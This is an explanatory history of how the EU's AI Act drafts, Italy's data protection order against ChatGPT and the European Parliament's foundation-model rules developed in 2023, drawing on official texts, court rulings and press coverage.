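# POLITICO Europe's Morning Tech and the AI Act after ChatGPT, January to June 2023

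## The newsletter, the draft law and the problem ChatGPT posed

Morning Tech is POLITICO Europe's newsletter on technology policy. POLITICO Europe, the European edition of the American news organisation Politico, started in 2015 and covers the daily business of the European Union's institutions from Brussels. In the first half of 2023 those institutions were still working on the AI Act, a draft regulation on artificial intelligence that the European Commission had proposed in April 2021. On 30 November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and writes text on request. Its popularity set off an argument in Brussels about whether the draft could handle such a product.

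POLITICO Europe has an open website and sells a subscription service, POLITICO Pro, to organisations that need to follow policy as it happens. According to the company's description of itself in the German Marshall Fund's *Digital Media Partnership*, subscribers get daily newsletters, news alerts and longer analysis, and POLITICO Europe's readers include decision-makers in government and business. In 2018, the cheapest Pro subscription cost about 7,000 euros a year, a price for companies, lobbyists and public bodies more than for private readers.

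Less is on record about Morning Tech itself. Ahmed's *Politico taps tech reporter Goujard to cover privacy*, an undated notice on a trade news site, names Clothilde Goujard as a former lead writer of POLITICO Europe's daily European tech newsletter, which is very probably Morning Tech. Politico's American newsroom appears to have a separate newsletter with the same title, and Mallory Culhane apparently took over that one in February 2023 (Roush, *Culhane becomes Politico's Morning Tech writer*, 2023). It is unclear who wrote the European newsletter that spring or how much of it non-subscribers could read. Issues from those months were not available, so the history below relies on official texts and other outlets' reporting.

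### How the EU makes a law

The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law. The European Parliament, whose members (MEPs) are directly elected, then works out its own version, and so does the Council, where ministers of the national governments meet. Once both have a position, they negotiate with the Commission in three-way talks called trilogues. The Parliament and the Council must both adopt the resulting text.

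The Council's presidency rotates between countries every six months. National officials go through a draft in a working party, the member states' ambassadors clear the result, and ministers adopt it. Ministers adopted the Council's text of the AI Act on 6 December 2022. The Parliament, the other legislator, had not finished its version, which Brando Benifei of Italy and Dragoș Tudorache of Romania were steering as co-rapporteurs. In *Artificial intelligence*, a law firm's briefing from early 2023, Sasdelli thought the full Parliament could vote in April and expected the Act to apply during 2025. So when ChatGPT reached the public, the Council had almost finished its text, but the Parliament could still rewrite its own.

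### Sorting AI by its use

In its 2021 launch speech, the European Commission described a framework that looks at "how AI is used, and what for" rather than at the technology itself, and sorts uses into four groups. The table gives examples from that speech and from a Commission official's talk the following week (Mazzini, 2021, *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*).

| Group | Example | Consequence |
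|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring (rating people on their behaviour) | Ban |
| High risk | Recruitment, medical devices | Requirements, and a conformity assessment before sale |
| Transparency risk | Chatbots | Duty to let people know that they are dealing with a machine |
| Minimal or no risk | Spam filters | No new duties |

The Commission expected the great majority of AI applications to fall into the lowest-risk group. The middle groups could overlap. For example, a chatbot that screened job applicants would have to meet the high-risk requirements and disclose that it was a machine.

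A system's risk group depended on its "intended purpose". The draft defined this as the use that the provider, the company putting the system on the market, intended and described in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. For example, a firm that sells software for ranking job applicants describes that use in its manual. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk areas (Annex III), so the firm knows before the first sale that it must meet the requirements for high-risk systems. Product-safety law usually works this way, and Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, describe the original proposal as a product-safety approach.

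### A product without an intended purpose

The same test gives no clear answer for ChatGPT. One person might ask it for a poem, which is harmless. A teacher might ask it to grade an essay, or an employer to judge a CV, and both of those uses involve areas on the high-risk list. The software is identical in all three cases, and OpenAI's documents cannot settle the risk category because OpenAI did not build the chatbot for any one of these uses. The user determines the category by choosing the use after the product has gone on the market, but the high-risk duties were supposed to apply before then.

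In *ChatGPT and the AI Act*, an essay published in the journal *Internet Policy Review* in February 2023, Natali Helberger and Nicholas Diakopoulos considered two ways to apply the draft law to systems like ChatGPT and objected to both. If the heavy duties began only when someone put a system to a high-risk use, they would come too late, because any bias, privacy violation or unlawfully used material in the training data would already have passed into all the applications that rely on the model. If every such system counted as high-risk because someone might use it that way, the law would risk over-regulation.

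Helberger and Diakopoulos thought scale made this worse. ChatGPT had about 100 million active users within months, and almost anyone could use it because it works in ordinary language. They doubted that legislators could list the resulting risks in advance, which is what Annex III requires, and the annex is hard to change afterwards. They pointed to a proposal then circulating in the Parliament to classify AI-generated text as high-risk if readers could mistake it for human writing. That addresses authenticity but does little about factual mistakes or people relying on a chatbot for legal advice.

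Helberger and Diakopoulos also worried that where the law cannot determine a system's purpose, the provider's terms of use will. OpenAI already had a list of "greater risk" uses, including healthcare, therapy, finance and news, and placed extra obligations on customers in those fields, though not all of those uses were high-risk under the Act. Helberger and Diakopoulos found such terms useful, but a company that writes its own terms has an incentive to push liability onto the weaker party.

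They proposed a separate "general-risk" category with duties suited to it. Providers of very large models would also have to monitor systemic risks regularly, as the biggest platforms must under the Digital Services Act, and regulators would check whether contracts were fair. The remedy was less developed than the diagnosis. Their main example of a suitable duty was "extraction fairness", which concerns companies taking creators' work as training data without permission, credit or payment, but they did not say what a provider would have to do to comply.

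### What governments had already agreed

National governments had run into the same gap a year before ChatGPT's release. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then held the Council presidency, circulated a compromise text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). A new article in it excluded general-purpose AI, meaning AI that people can put to many uses, including ones its maker did not plan. Under that article such systems had no intended purpose in the Act's sense, and selling or using one triggered none of the Act's requirements.

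France took the opposite course during its Council presidency. In May 2022 it deleted the Slovenian article and brought general-purpose systems that "may be used as high risk AI systems" into the law's scope, as the advocacy group Open Future noted in *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022). The French draft, published by the Council of the EU (2022), defined these systems by their "generally applicable functions" and gave examples such as image recognition, translation and question answering, the last of which fairly describes what a chatbot does.

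The Czech presidency reworked the French articles over the following autumn. On 18 November 2022, twelve days before ChatGPT came out, the ambassadors unanimously agreed to send the final version to ministers without changes. Ministers adopted that version, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), on 6 December.

Article 4b of the Council's text covered any general-purpose system that might be used as a high-risk system or as a component of one. Such a system would have to meet the high-risk requirements, but only after the Commission had adapted them in an implementing act, a form of secondary legislation. The Commission would have 18 months from the AI Act's entry into force to do this. Providers would have to assess their own conformity, keep technical documentation for ten years and give any company that built a high-risk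 product on their system the information it needed to comply. Because general-purpose AI lacked an intended purpose, the Council redefined the phrase for these systems to mean *possible* high-risk use.

Under Article 4c, a provider that explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in its instructions was exempt from Article 4b. Helberger and Diakopoulos thought this left providers with almost no incentive to think about safety from the start. The article is somewhat stricter than their account suggests. The provider had to make the exclusion in good faith, could not rely on it if it had "sufficient reasons" to expect misuse, and had to act on any misuse it learned of. Good faith would probably have been hard to show for a chatbot that people were known to use on CVs and school essays. But the Council did not define "sufficient reasons", which left providers room to argue that they qualified for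 the exemption.

Industry disliked the Council's approach for another reason. The employers' federation BusinessEurope objected that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic of the risk-based approach", which ties duties to particular uses.

There was also some confusion about who would fill in the details. The regulatory news service MLex wrote in *EU will struggle to keep AI rules up to date* (2023) that the arrangement let the Commission make binding rules unilaterally. But the Council had chosen this instrument, an implementing act, because it ensured that member states would "keep the final say" on how the requirements applied, according to the explanatory note sent to ministers.

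### Did ChatGPT break the plan?

On 17 March 2023, MLex published an article that was partly a reply to POLITICO. A POLITICO headline had claimed that ChatGPT "broke the EU plan to regulate AI", and MLex quoted the reason given, that ChatGPT "can serve both the benign and the malignant". MLex objected that member states were already debating how to treat such systems before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It warned that politicians might rewrite the law each time a new product attracted enough hype.

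Others had said similar things that month. Stuart Russell, a British-American AI researcher, told an event at the European Parliament on 7 March that lawmakers should not keep rewriting the rules to suit "the latest fad", because the law would then be immediately out of date. Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, told MEPs on 2 March that the Commission would not regulate ChatGPT because it was one specific application and there would be a different one tomorrow.

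MLex is right about the dates. Slovenia's text of November 2021 already contained the central point, that a general-purpose system has no intended purpose, and it mentioned "generative AI systems" that produce text, video or images. Governments had therefore considered this kind of AI before ChatGPT, although the headline could be read to mean otherwise.

POLITICO's reason is still a good one, at least against the Commission's original proposal. MLex itself reported that the 2021 proposal did not address general-purpose AI. A law that classifies systems by intended purpose will be hard to apply to one that serves good and bad purposes equally well. But ChatGPT did not create that flaw, which had been in the proposal since April 2021.

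It would also be wrong to conclude that governments had solved the problem because they had discussed it. They had agreed that rules should exist and left the content for later. Tudorache called this kicking "the can down the road" and promised that MEPs would make the draft "futureproof". (MLex thought that both sides were postponing decisions to some degree, and that this might be prudent.)

The Council's negotiators also seem to have had a product other than ChatGPT in mind. In their note to ministers, they explained the new rules using the case in which general-purpose technology "gets integrated into another system", as when a business buys a component, whereas ChatGPT went straight to the public. The Council's text exempted people using AI for purely personal purposes from nearly all duties, and Helberger and Diakopoulos complained that the Act largely left out end users even though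 some of the risks come from what they do. Gstrein and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the popularity of ChatGPT and similar systems "surprised" EU legislators. That is compatible with MLex's chronology, since governments could foresee the technology without foreseeing that 100 million people would be using it by January.

So "broke" is too strong, and "exposed" would be closer. Russell's warning is a reason not to write a clause about ChatGPT, but a much weaker reason not to write rules for general-purpose AI as a class, and the Council's definition names functions rather than products. In March 2023, nobody could know whether rules for the class would become outdated any less quickly.

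Breton himself answered that existing law already covered the concerns about ChatGPT. He asked where the data came from and whether people had consented to its use. As MLex pointed out, those questions seem to fall under the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, rather than the AI Act. The GDPR had been in force for years, and Italy's data protection authority used it against ChatGPT before the end of March.

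## Italy's order against ChatGPT

The GDPR covers almost any organisation that handles information about identifiable people, whatever its product is for. A regulator could therefore apply it to ChatGPT without first deciding whether the chatbot was high-risk. It also binds companies outside the EU that offer services, free or paid, to people inside it. Such a company must have a legal basis for each use of personal data, such as the person's consent, and tell people what it does with their data. The newspaper Il Foglio (2023) wrote on 1 April that the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, had reminded the public that Europe already regulated AI through its data protection law.

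### From a leak to an emergency order

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. For subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, it may also have exposed names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of credit cards. OpenAI fixed the bug the same day and warned everyone the bug may have affected, including 440 people in Italy, according to the Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that concluded its investigation.

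The Garante opened that investigation on its own initiative after press reports of the leak, and soon extended it beyond the leak. It complained that OpenAI had not properly informed users, or the other people whose data it had collected, and had no legal basis for using personal data to train its models. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, which the Garante treated as inaccurate processing of their data. OpenAI said the service was for people over 13 but did not check anyone's age, so children might see unsuitable answers. The press release that VareseNews (2023) reprinted most emphasized the lack of a legal basis.

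The Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, signed the order alone on 30 March under an emergency procedure, and the Garante made it public the next day. Its four-member board normally takes such decisions. The board had to confirm the order within a month or it would lapse, and did so on 8 April. OpenAI had 20 days to explain what it was doing to comply. For the most serious breaches, the GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

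The order temporarily limited the processing of personal data of people in Italy. This was legally narrower than a ban on ChatGPT, though people often call it one. OpenAI responded by blocking access from the country, as the European Audiovisual Observatory recorded. The jurist Vitalba Azzollini (2023), in *Qual è la vera posta in gioco su privacy e intelligenza artificiale*, apparently objected at the time to descriptions of the order as a block on the service. The Garante had encouraged the confusion by beginning its press release with the words "Stop a ChatGPT".

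The distinction hardly mattered for users, because OpenAI could not run their accounts without processing their data. It mattered more for everyone else, because blocking Italian users did not help Italians whose data OpenAI had already used in training, and people in other countries could still ask the chatbot about them.

### The nine conditions

On 3 April, OpenAI offered to meet the Garante, and its managers spoke to the board by video two days later. On 11 April, the board agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met the first seven of nine conditions by the end of the month, and it announced the decision the next day. The table lists the conditions in the Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) and the responses OpenAI later reported to the authority.

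| Condition | Deadline | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Explain to users and non-users how it uses personal data for training | 30 April | Published an explanation in its privacy policy and help pages |
| Let users and non-users object to the use of data about them obtained from third parties | 30 April | Published an online form |
| Correct false personal data on request, or erase it if correction is technically impossible | 30 April | Took requests by form or email, but was still researching correction |
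| Show people the privacy notice before they register | 30 April | Put links on the home, login and registration pages |
| Stop citing contract as the legal basis for training on users' data, and rely on consent or legitimate interest | 30 April | Chose legitimate interest |
| Let users object to training on their data, if it chose legitimate interest | 30 April | Offered an opt-out form |
| Ask users' ages and exclude those under age | 30 April | Refused under-13s; required those aged 13 to 17 to confirm a parent's consent |
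| Submit a plan for verifying ages | 31 May, to start by 30 September | Suggested methods in May and chose a contractor in September |
| Run an information campaign in Italy's main media, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Gave a newspaper interview and bought newspaper notices without prior agreement |

OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions, and the Garante announced the service's return the same day. Some changes were modest. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*, a short notice from a privacy professionals' association, describes OpenAI as giving "greater visibility" to its privacy policy and its opt-out form for users. OpenAI also added a form for Europeans who objected to training on their personal data.

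### What the changes left open

The complaint about missing information came closest to being resolved. Until the order, OpenAI's privacy policy was only in English, was hard to find during registration and did not mention the data of people who had never used ChatGPT. Its new notice covered these people. But people who do not use ChatGPT have little reason to visit OpenAI's website, so the Garante also wanted a campaign on radio and television. It protested on 18 May that OpenAI had gone ahead without its agreement, and in June said the company's further plans for newspapers and television fell below expectations.

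The April age check relied on the date of birth or age the user entered, so a child could lie. Stronger checks came later through Yoti, an age verification company. Users could verify their age with an identity document or a credit card, or have Yoti estimate it from a selfie. OpenAI said these estimates were off by 1.79 years on average.

OpenAI made less progress on accuracy. In November 2023, it told the Garante that it corrected false statements about people where it could, for example through further training, and otherwise kept the person's information out of ChatGPT's answers. Withholding the information may stop the chatbot from repeating a falsehood, but it does not give the person the accurate answer they asked for.

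The largest gap concerned the legal basis for training. A company can rely on a contract when it needs someone's data to provide what that person signed up for. Legitimate interest is more flexible. The company may use people's data without asking if it needs the data for a legitimate purpose and their interests and rights do not outweigh that purpose. It is up to them to object. With consent, the company must ask first.

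It would have been nearly impossible for OpenAI to ask people's permission before using most of the training data. OpenAI told the Garante that more than 99% of the data in the first stage of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a huge free collection of web pages. It also said it could not exclude personal information in advance, because the model needed that information to learn how language works and to answer questions.

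The Garante's condition on legal basis covered only users' data. For people whose data OpenAI had taken from the web, the Garante required an explanation and a way to object, but did not specify a legal basis. For users, it let OpenAI choose between consent and legitimate interest, and did not rule on whether the choice was valid. In its order of 11 April, the Garante expressly reserved judgement on any violations. ChatGPT returned to Italy before anyone had decided whether OpenAI had been allowed to train it on this data.

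### Was Italy right to act alone?

The emergency procedure drew criticism at once. In a message to an Italian mailing list, which Benedetto (2023) quoted in reply, Carlo Blengino pointed out that the order did not explain its extraordinary urgency. The objection is fair, because ChatGPT had been available for four months and OpenAI had fixed the leak ten days earlier.

The complaint about training data potentially concerned anyone with personal information online, and OpenAI was still using such data. The order can also look disproportionate if it is judged only by the leak that prompted the investigation, because the whole country lost access over a leak that may have affected 440 people in Italy. Ruben Razzante (2023), in *Intelligenza artificiale, dal Garante un altolà opportuno*, defended the order as a timely halt and noted that no other authority in the world had taken such a decision.

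The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) defends the order on the grounds that it led within weeks to concrete changes in a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that OpenAI would not have made them voluntarily. The last claim is probably too strong. OpenAI says it began documenting its legal basis in January 2023, and it updated its privacy policy on 14 March, before the order. But that update didn't cover non-users, and the Garante got them a notice and an objection form within a month of the order.

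Italy acted alone partly because of how the GDPR works. When a company has its main EU office in one member state, that country's authority leads on cross-border cases. OpenAI had no EU office when ChatGPT launched, so it had no lead authority and each national regulator could act on its own territory.

Two weeks later, on 13 April, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, discussed the Italian case and set up a task force "to foster cooperation and to exchange information on possible enforcement actions", as quoted in Advanced Television's *EDPB ChatGPT taskforce* (2023). Authorities in Spain, France and several German states also opened investigations that spring.

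The task force did not report until May 2024. Its report examined, among other things, whether companies may lawfully collect training data from the web, but its views were preliminary and did not bind the national investigations, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *EDPB report on the work of the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024). The task force was firmer on accuracy, finding that OpenAI's transparency measures helped people avoid misreading ChatGPT's output but were "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle" (quoted in Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024)).

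By March 2026, no authority outside Italy had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. This weakens the case for waiting for a joint approach. Such an approach might have produced a more consistent reading of the law, but there is little evidence that it would have changed ChatGPT as quickly.

### The fine and its annulment

The Garante continued its investigation after the service returned. It sent OpenAI formal charges in January 2024, decided the case on 2 November and announced the result on 20 December. It fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

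The judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court that later heard OpenAI's challenge, lists five violations. According to the Garante, OpenAI had failed to:

- notify the Garante of the March 2023 leak;
- show that it had identified a legal basis for training before it began;
- give people adequate information;
- set up age verification;
- carry out the campaign ordered in April 2023.

OpenAI had reported the leak to the Irish authority within 72 hours, expecting it to inform the other national authorities. The Garante replied that OpenAI had no EU office at the time and so had to notify Italy directly.

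On legal basis, OpenAI argued that it had released ChatGPT as a free research preview without expecting it to become a major consumer service, and that the GDPR applied only once people in the EU adopted it as a service. But OpenAI also said it started work on the required assessment on 11 January 2023, six weeks after the release. The Garante could therefore find a violation from the dates and missing records, without deciding whether legitimate interest can justify training on personal data from the web. The five violations do not include accuracy, which was one of the original complaints.

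OpenAI called the decision "disproportionate" and said it would appeal (AP's *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*). The Cross-Border Data Forum's article also questions the size of the fine, which was close to the €20 million imposed on Clearview AI, a company widely criticised for mass biometric surveillance. However, it considers the findings hard to contest.

In March 2025, the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full sum. On 18 March 2026, it annulled the whole decision because the Garante no longer had the power to make it. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as the company's EU establishment on 15 February 2024, nearly nine months before the Garante decided. In the court's view, the Irish authority then became the lead authority, and the Garante should have handed over the case.

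The Garante had argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before that date, and it had sent Ireland only the material on continuing ones. The court disagreed, relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion under which a pending case moves if the company gains a main EU establishment before the final decision. It added that an authority would otherwise have to judge the nature of each breach before knowing whether it was competent to do so. The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR, and it did not annul the 2023 emergency order.

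Lawyers disagree about what happens to the alleged violations. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) presumes that the Irish authority will take them up. Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), doubt that it can, because its power comes from OpenAI's Dublin office and the conduct ended before that office had any legal role. If they are right, a company under investigation could open an EU office before the decision, and no regulator could then act on breaches that had already ended. They suggest that the EU Court of Justice may have to settle the point.

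As of November 2026, the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) ended with the annulment and listed no appeal by the Garante, though that does not rule one out. In *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), published on 4 December, Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced that several companies had agreed not to train models on private messages, but it did not name them or mention ChatGPT's launch. The Italian case has so far produced no lasting fine and no ruling on whether OpenAI could lawfully train ChatGPT on personal data from the web.

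## How the Parliament wrote rules for foundation models

While the Garante was dealing with OpenAI in the spring of 2023, MEPs were deciding what the AI Act should require of the models behind chatbots. As late as April 2022, the lead committees' first report had largely kept the Commission's approach, under which the high-risk duties did not apply to a system with no high-risk purpose. *Paving the path towards general purpose AI systems regulation*, an article on the legal website MediaLaws, calls the absence of rules for general-purpose AI a conscious policy choice that lawmakers later reversed.

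### From AI-generated text to the models behind it

In early 2023 the co-rapporteurs favoured listing human-sounding AI text as high-risk, an idea Helberger and Diakopoulos had criticised. This would have fitted the law's existing structure, since it needed only another entry in Annex III. But the listing would have depended little on the text's purpose, so a harmless poem might have brought the same duties as a fake news report. The Parliament's summary of its final position does not include the idea among the additions to the high-risk list.

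On 14 March, the day OpenAI released GPT-4, the co-rapporteurs presented a plan to regulate general-purpose AI itself. They defined it as a system "trained on broad data at scale", designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. *Regulators are coming for OpenAI—but slowly* (Meyer, 2023), drawing on reporting by the news site Euractiv, reports that providers would have to undergo external audits and address bias in their training data.

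In a policy brief that April, a group of AI researchers urged the EU to regulate the original developers. The group included Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute and Timnit Gebru of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and another 57 people and organisations signed the brief. Like Helberger and Diakopoulos, the researchers thought that rules applying only to later uses of a model would come too late to address risks from its development, according to the Mozilla Foundation. Such rules would also let developers profit from applications built on their models without taking responsibility for them.

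The researchers also opposed letting developers avoid their duties with a standard disclaimer, which was their main disagreement with the Council's text. They liked the Council's broad definition of general-purpose AI and warned against rules written only for chatbots. Kak wanted the law to treat general-purpose models as high-risk, but the Parliament eventually declined to do so.

Twelve MEPs published an open letter on 17 April, partly in response to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had called for a six-month pause on developing models more powerful than GPT-4. The MEPs disagreed with the institute's "more alarmist statements" but shared some of its concerns, and said they would write rules for powerful general-purpose AI within the AI Act (SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI* (2023)). They also asked the presidents of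 the Commission and the United States to hold a global summit on AI.

The committees had planned to vote on 26 April but postponed the vote because of ChatGPT and other new systems, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, emergence of new artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT*. The political groups reached a deal on 27 April.

The copyright rule came very late. A source cited in the Reuters article *EU proposes new copyright rules for generative AI* (Mukherjee, Foo and Coulter, 2023) said MEPs had drawn it up in the previous two weeks. Some committee members had first proposed banning the use of copyrighted material to train generative AI, then accepted a disclosure rule. The article reported that companies would have to disclose "any copyrighted material" they had used, but the adopted text required only a summary.

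### The two votes

The Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees adopted the text on 11 May by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*. The main dispute was over a ban on facial recognition and other biometric identification, which the centre-right EPP group opposed. The ban survived a separate vote by 58 to 10, with 36 abstentions. Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council* reported that only The Left group did not support the text as a whole.

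The full Parliament approved its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's official record, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Trilogue talks were due to start that evening, a speed that Meyer (2023) called "extraordinary" in *Europe’s A.I. Act enters the final stretch*.

### What providers would have had to do

The adopted amendments, in the European Parliament's *Texts adopted* (2023), define a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale", "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks. This is almost exactly the March definition of general-purpose AI. General-purpose AI systems became a separate category, defined as systems that people can adapt to many applications their makers did not specifically design them for. Under these definitions, GPT-4 is a foundation model, and ChatGPT is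 a general-purpose AI system built on it.

A new Article 28b set out the duties of a foundation model's provider:

| Subject | Duty |
|---|---|
| Risks | Identify, reduce and mitigate foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document any that remain |
| Training data | Use only datasets under suitable governance, with checks on sources and bias |
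| Performance | Achieve "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity throughout the model's life |
| Environment | Follow standards for reducing energy use and waste, once these exist, and make energy and resource use measurable |
| Documentation | Give companies building on the model the information they need to comply, and keep the technical documentation available to authorities for ten years |
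| Quality management | Set up a system to ensure and document compliance |
| Registration | Enter the model in a public EU database |

Interpretability means that people can understand how a model produces its output, and corrigibility means that they can correct the model. The article did not define an "appropriate level" of either and left much of the detail to technical standards and later guidance.

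Providers of foundation models used for generative AI had three further duties, as did companies that specialised someone else's model for that purpose:

- They had to follow the Act's existing transparency rule for chatbots. An accompanying recital, or explanatory passage, describes the aim as making clear that an AI system, not a human, generated the content.
- They had to build in adequate safeguards against content that breaks EU law, without harming freedom of expression.
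- They had to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their use of copyrighted training data.

Providers had to meet Article 28b's requirements before a model went on the market, whether they sold it alone, built it into a product or offered it through an API, which lets other companies' software use the model. This avoided the problem with intended purpose, because the duties depended on the kind of model and applied even if nobody knew what people would use it for.

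Another recital specifies that these duties "do not amount to considering foundation models as high risk AI systems". A company that built a hiring tool on such a model would still have to meet the separate high-risk requirements. The law firm Sidley wrote in *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* that when one company built applications on another's model through an API, both would probably count as providers.

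*Paving the path* criticised the Parliament and the Council for not assessing whether the law should regulate a particular technology at all. The rest of the Act mostly regulated uses, and restrictions on a technology can affect its development more than restrictions on one application. The criticism is partly fair. The Parliament's recitals give reasons for putting duties on the original provider, including the complexity of the models and the weak position of companies that build on them, but do not show that every foundation model is risky enough to need all the duties.

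The Parliament also exempted many free and open-source AI components from the Act, and its May press release presented this as support for innovation. The release did not mention that the exemption excluded foundation models. A research group that gave away its foundation model would have had the same basic duties under Article 28b as OpenAI.

Breaches of those duties could bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher. The €40 million or 7% in Sidley's summary was the ceiling for using AI in ways the Act banned. The foundation model ceiling was half the GDPR's maximum for the most serious breaches.

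### GPT-4 under three drafts

If a small firm had used GPT-4 through OpenAI's API to build software that ranks job applicants, OpenAI's duties would have differed considerably between the drafts.

Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, OpenAI would have had very few obligations. GPT-4 had no high-risk intended purpose, so OpenAI's main duty would have been to follow the transparency rule for chatbots. The small firm, as the provider of a high-risk system, would have had to show that the training data, which it did not control, met the Act's quality requirements. *Paving the path* described this kind of compliance as very difficult or even impossible without rules for the original developer.

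Under the co-rapporteurs' March plan, OpenAI would have had to submit GPT-4 to external audits of its performance, predictability, safety and interpretability. It would also have had to check its datasets for bias, mitigate any it found, and document any risks it could not mitigate. A company that substantially modified such a system before distributing or deploying it would have counted as the provider of a high-risk system. Meyer presumed such companies would include Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner.

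Under the June text, OpenAI would have had to meet all the requirements in the table and the three duties for generative AI. OpenAI would also have had to help the small firm comply for as long as it offered the API, unless it handed over enough information or restricted the service so that the firm could comply without further help. However, the June text no longer included the strict audit requirement that Meyer described. It mentioned independent experts only as an example of a suitable way to assess a model. According to one recital, methods for third-party audits were "still under development".

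OpenAI would have had to change its disclosure practices in particular. Its report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety, gave no details of how the company built the dataset or how much computing power it used. The June text required a public account of copyrighted training data, though not the publication of everything OpenAI had withheld.

### Could companies comply?

On 15 June, the day after the plenary vote, researchers at Stanford University published a test of how far existing practice fell short of the Parliament's text. In *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) identified 22 requirements for foundation model providers in the text. They assessed ten providers and their main models on the 12 they could meaningfully check from public information.

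Three of these requirements covered data, two covered computing resources, four covered the model itself and three covered its deployment. The researchers wrote a scale from 0 to 4 for each requirement, for a maximum total of 48. Two of them scored every provider independently, and the whole team then settled the final scores by discussion. The two scorers' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

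No provider came close to full marks. BLOOM, an open model from Hugging Face and the BigScience project, scored highest with 36. Tech Brew (2023) reported scores of 27 for Google's PaLM 2, 25 for GPT-4 and 21 for Meta's LLaMA. Anthropic's Claude, AI21 Labs' Jurassic-2 and Aleph Alpha's Luminous each scored below 10, according to Techzine's *Research*.

Providers did worst on copyright, energy use, risk mitigation and evaluation. None of the ten explained which risks it had failed to mitigate and why. Kevin Klyman, one of the researchers, told Axios (*Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds*, 2023) that "we cannot tell just how risky some foundation models are" because companies often did not disclose how well their safeguards worked. A low score therefore indicated poor disclosure more than a dangerous model.

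Open and closed models tended to fall short in different areas. EleutherAI, which released its model openly, scored 19 out of 20 on data and computing resources. Google scored 11 out of 12 on deployment, because a company that keeps control of its model can more easily monitor how people use it.

Bommasani and colleagues concluded that compliance was feasible. They took the better of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's scores on each requirement and got a total of 42. This shows that nearly all the practices already existed somewhere, but it is weaker evidence that one company could adopt them all, because it combines the disclosure of an open project with the control of a closed one. The researchers did not consider this a serious obstacle, since closed companies could disclose more and open projects could improve their documentation.

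The test also left out some of the most demanding requirements because outsiders could not assess them. The researchers acknowledged that their scores therefore underestimated how hard full compliance would be. They based the scales on their own interpretation of a vague draft and did not present their work as a legal ruling. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt that the June text only required what companies were already doing.

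### What survived in the final Act

Negotiators in the trilogue kept the Parliament's decision to put duties on the model itself but dropped its single set of duties for all providers. In November 2023, Spain, which then held the Council presidency, proposed giving the Commission sole power to enforce certain rules for foundation models and requiring extra testing of "high-impact" ones (Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023)). Negotiators reached political agreement in December, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

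The final text replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" but kept a similar definition. Bommasani, Hau and colleagues (2024), in *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act*, compared it with the Parliament's version:

| | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Same treatment for all providers | Extra duties for models with "systemic risk" |
| Main audience for disclosures | The public | Authorities and companies building on the model |
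| Training data | Public summary of copyrighted data | Public summary of training data in general |
| Open-source models | No exemption | Exemption from many duties, unless the model has systemic risk |
| Maximum fine | €10 million or 2% of turnover | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

By default, a model falls into the systemic-risk group if its training used at least 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Its provider must evaluate the model, mitigate risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. For other models, most of the duties concern documentation, and only the duty to respect copyright law requires providers to do more than disclose information. Bommasani and colleagues cited estimates that eight models, including GPT-4, met the threshold in August 2024.

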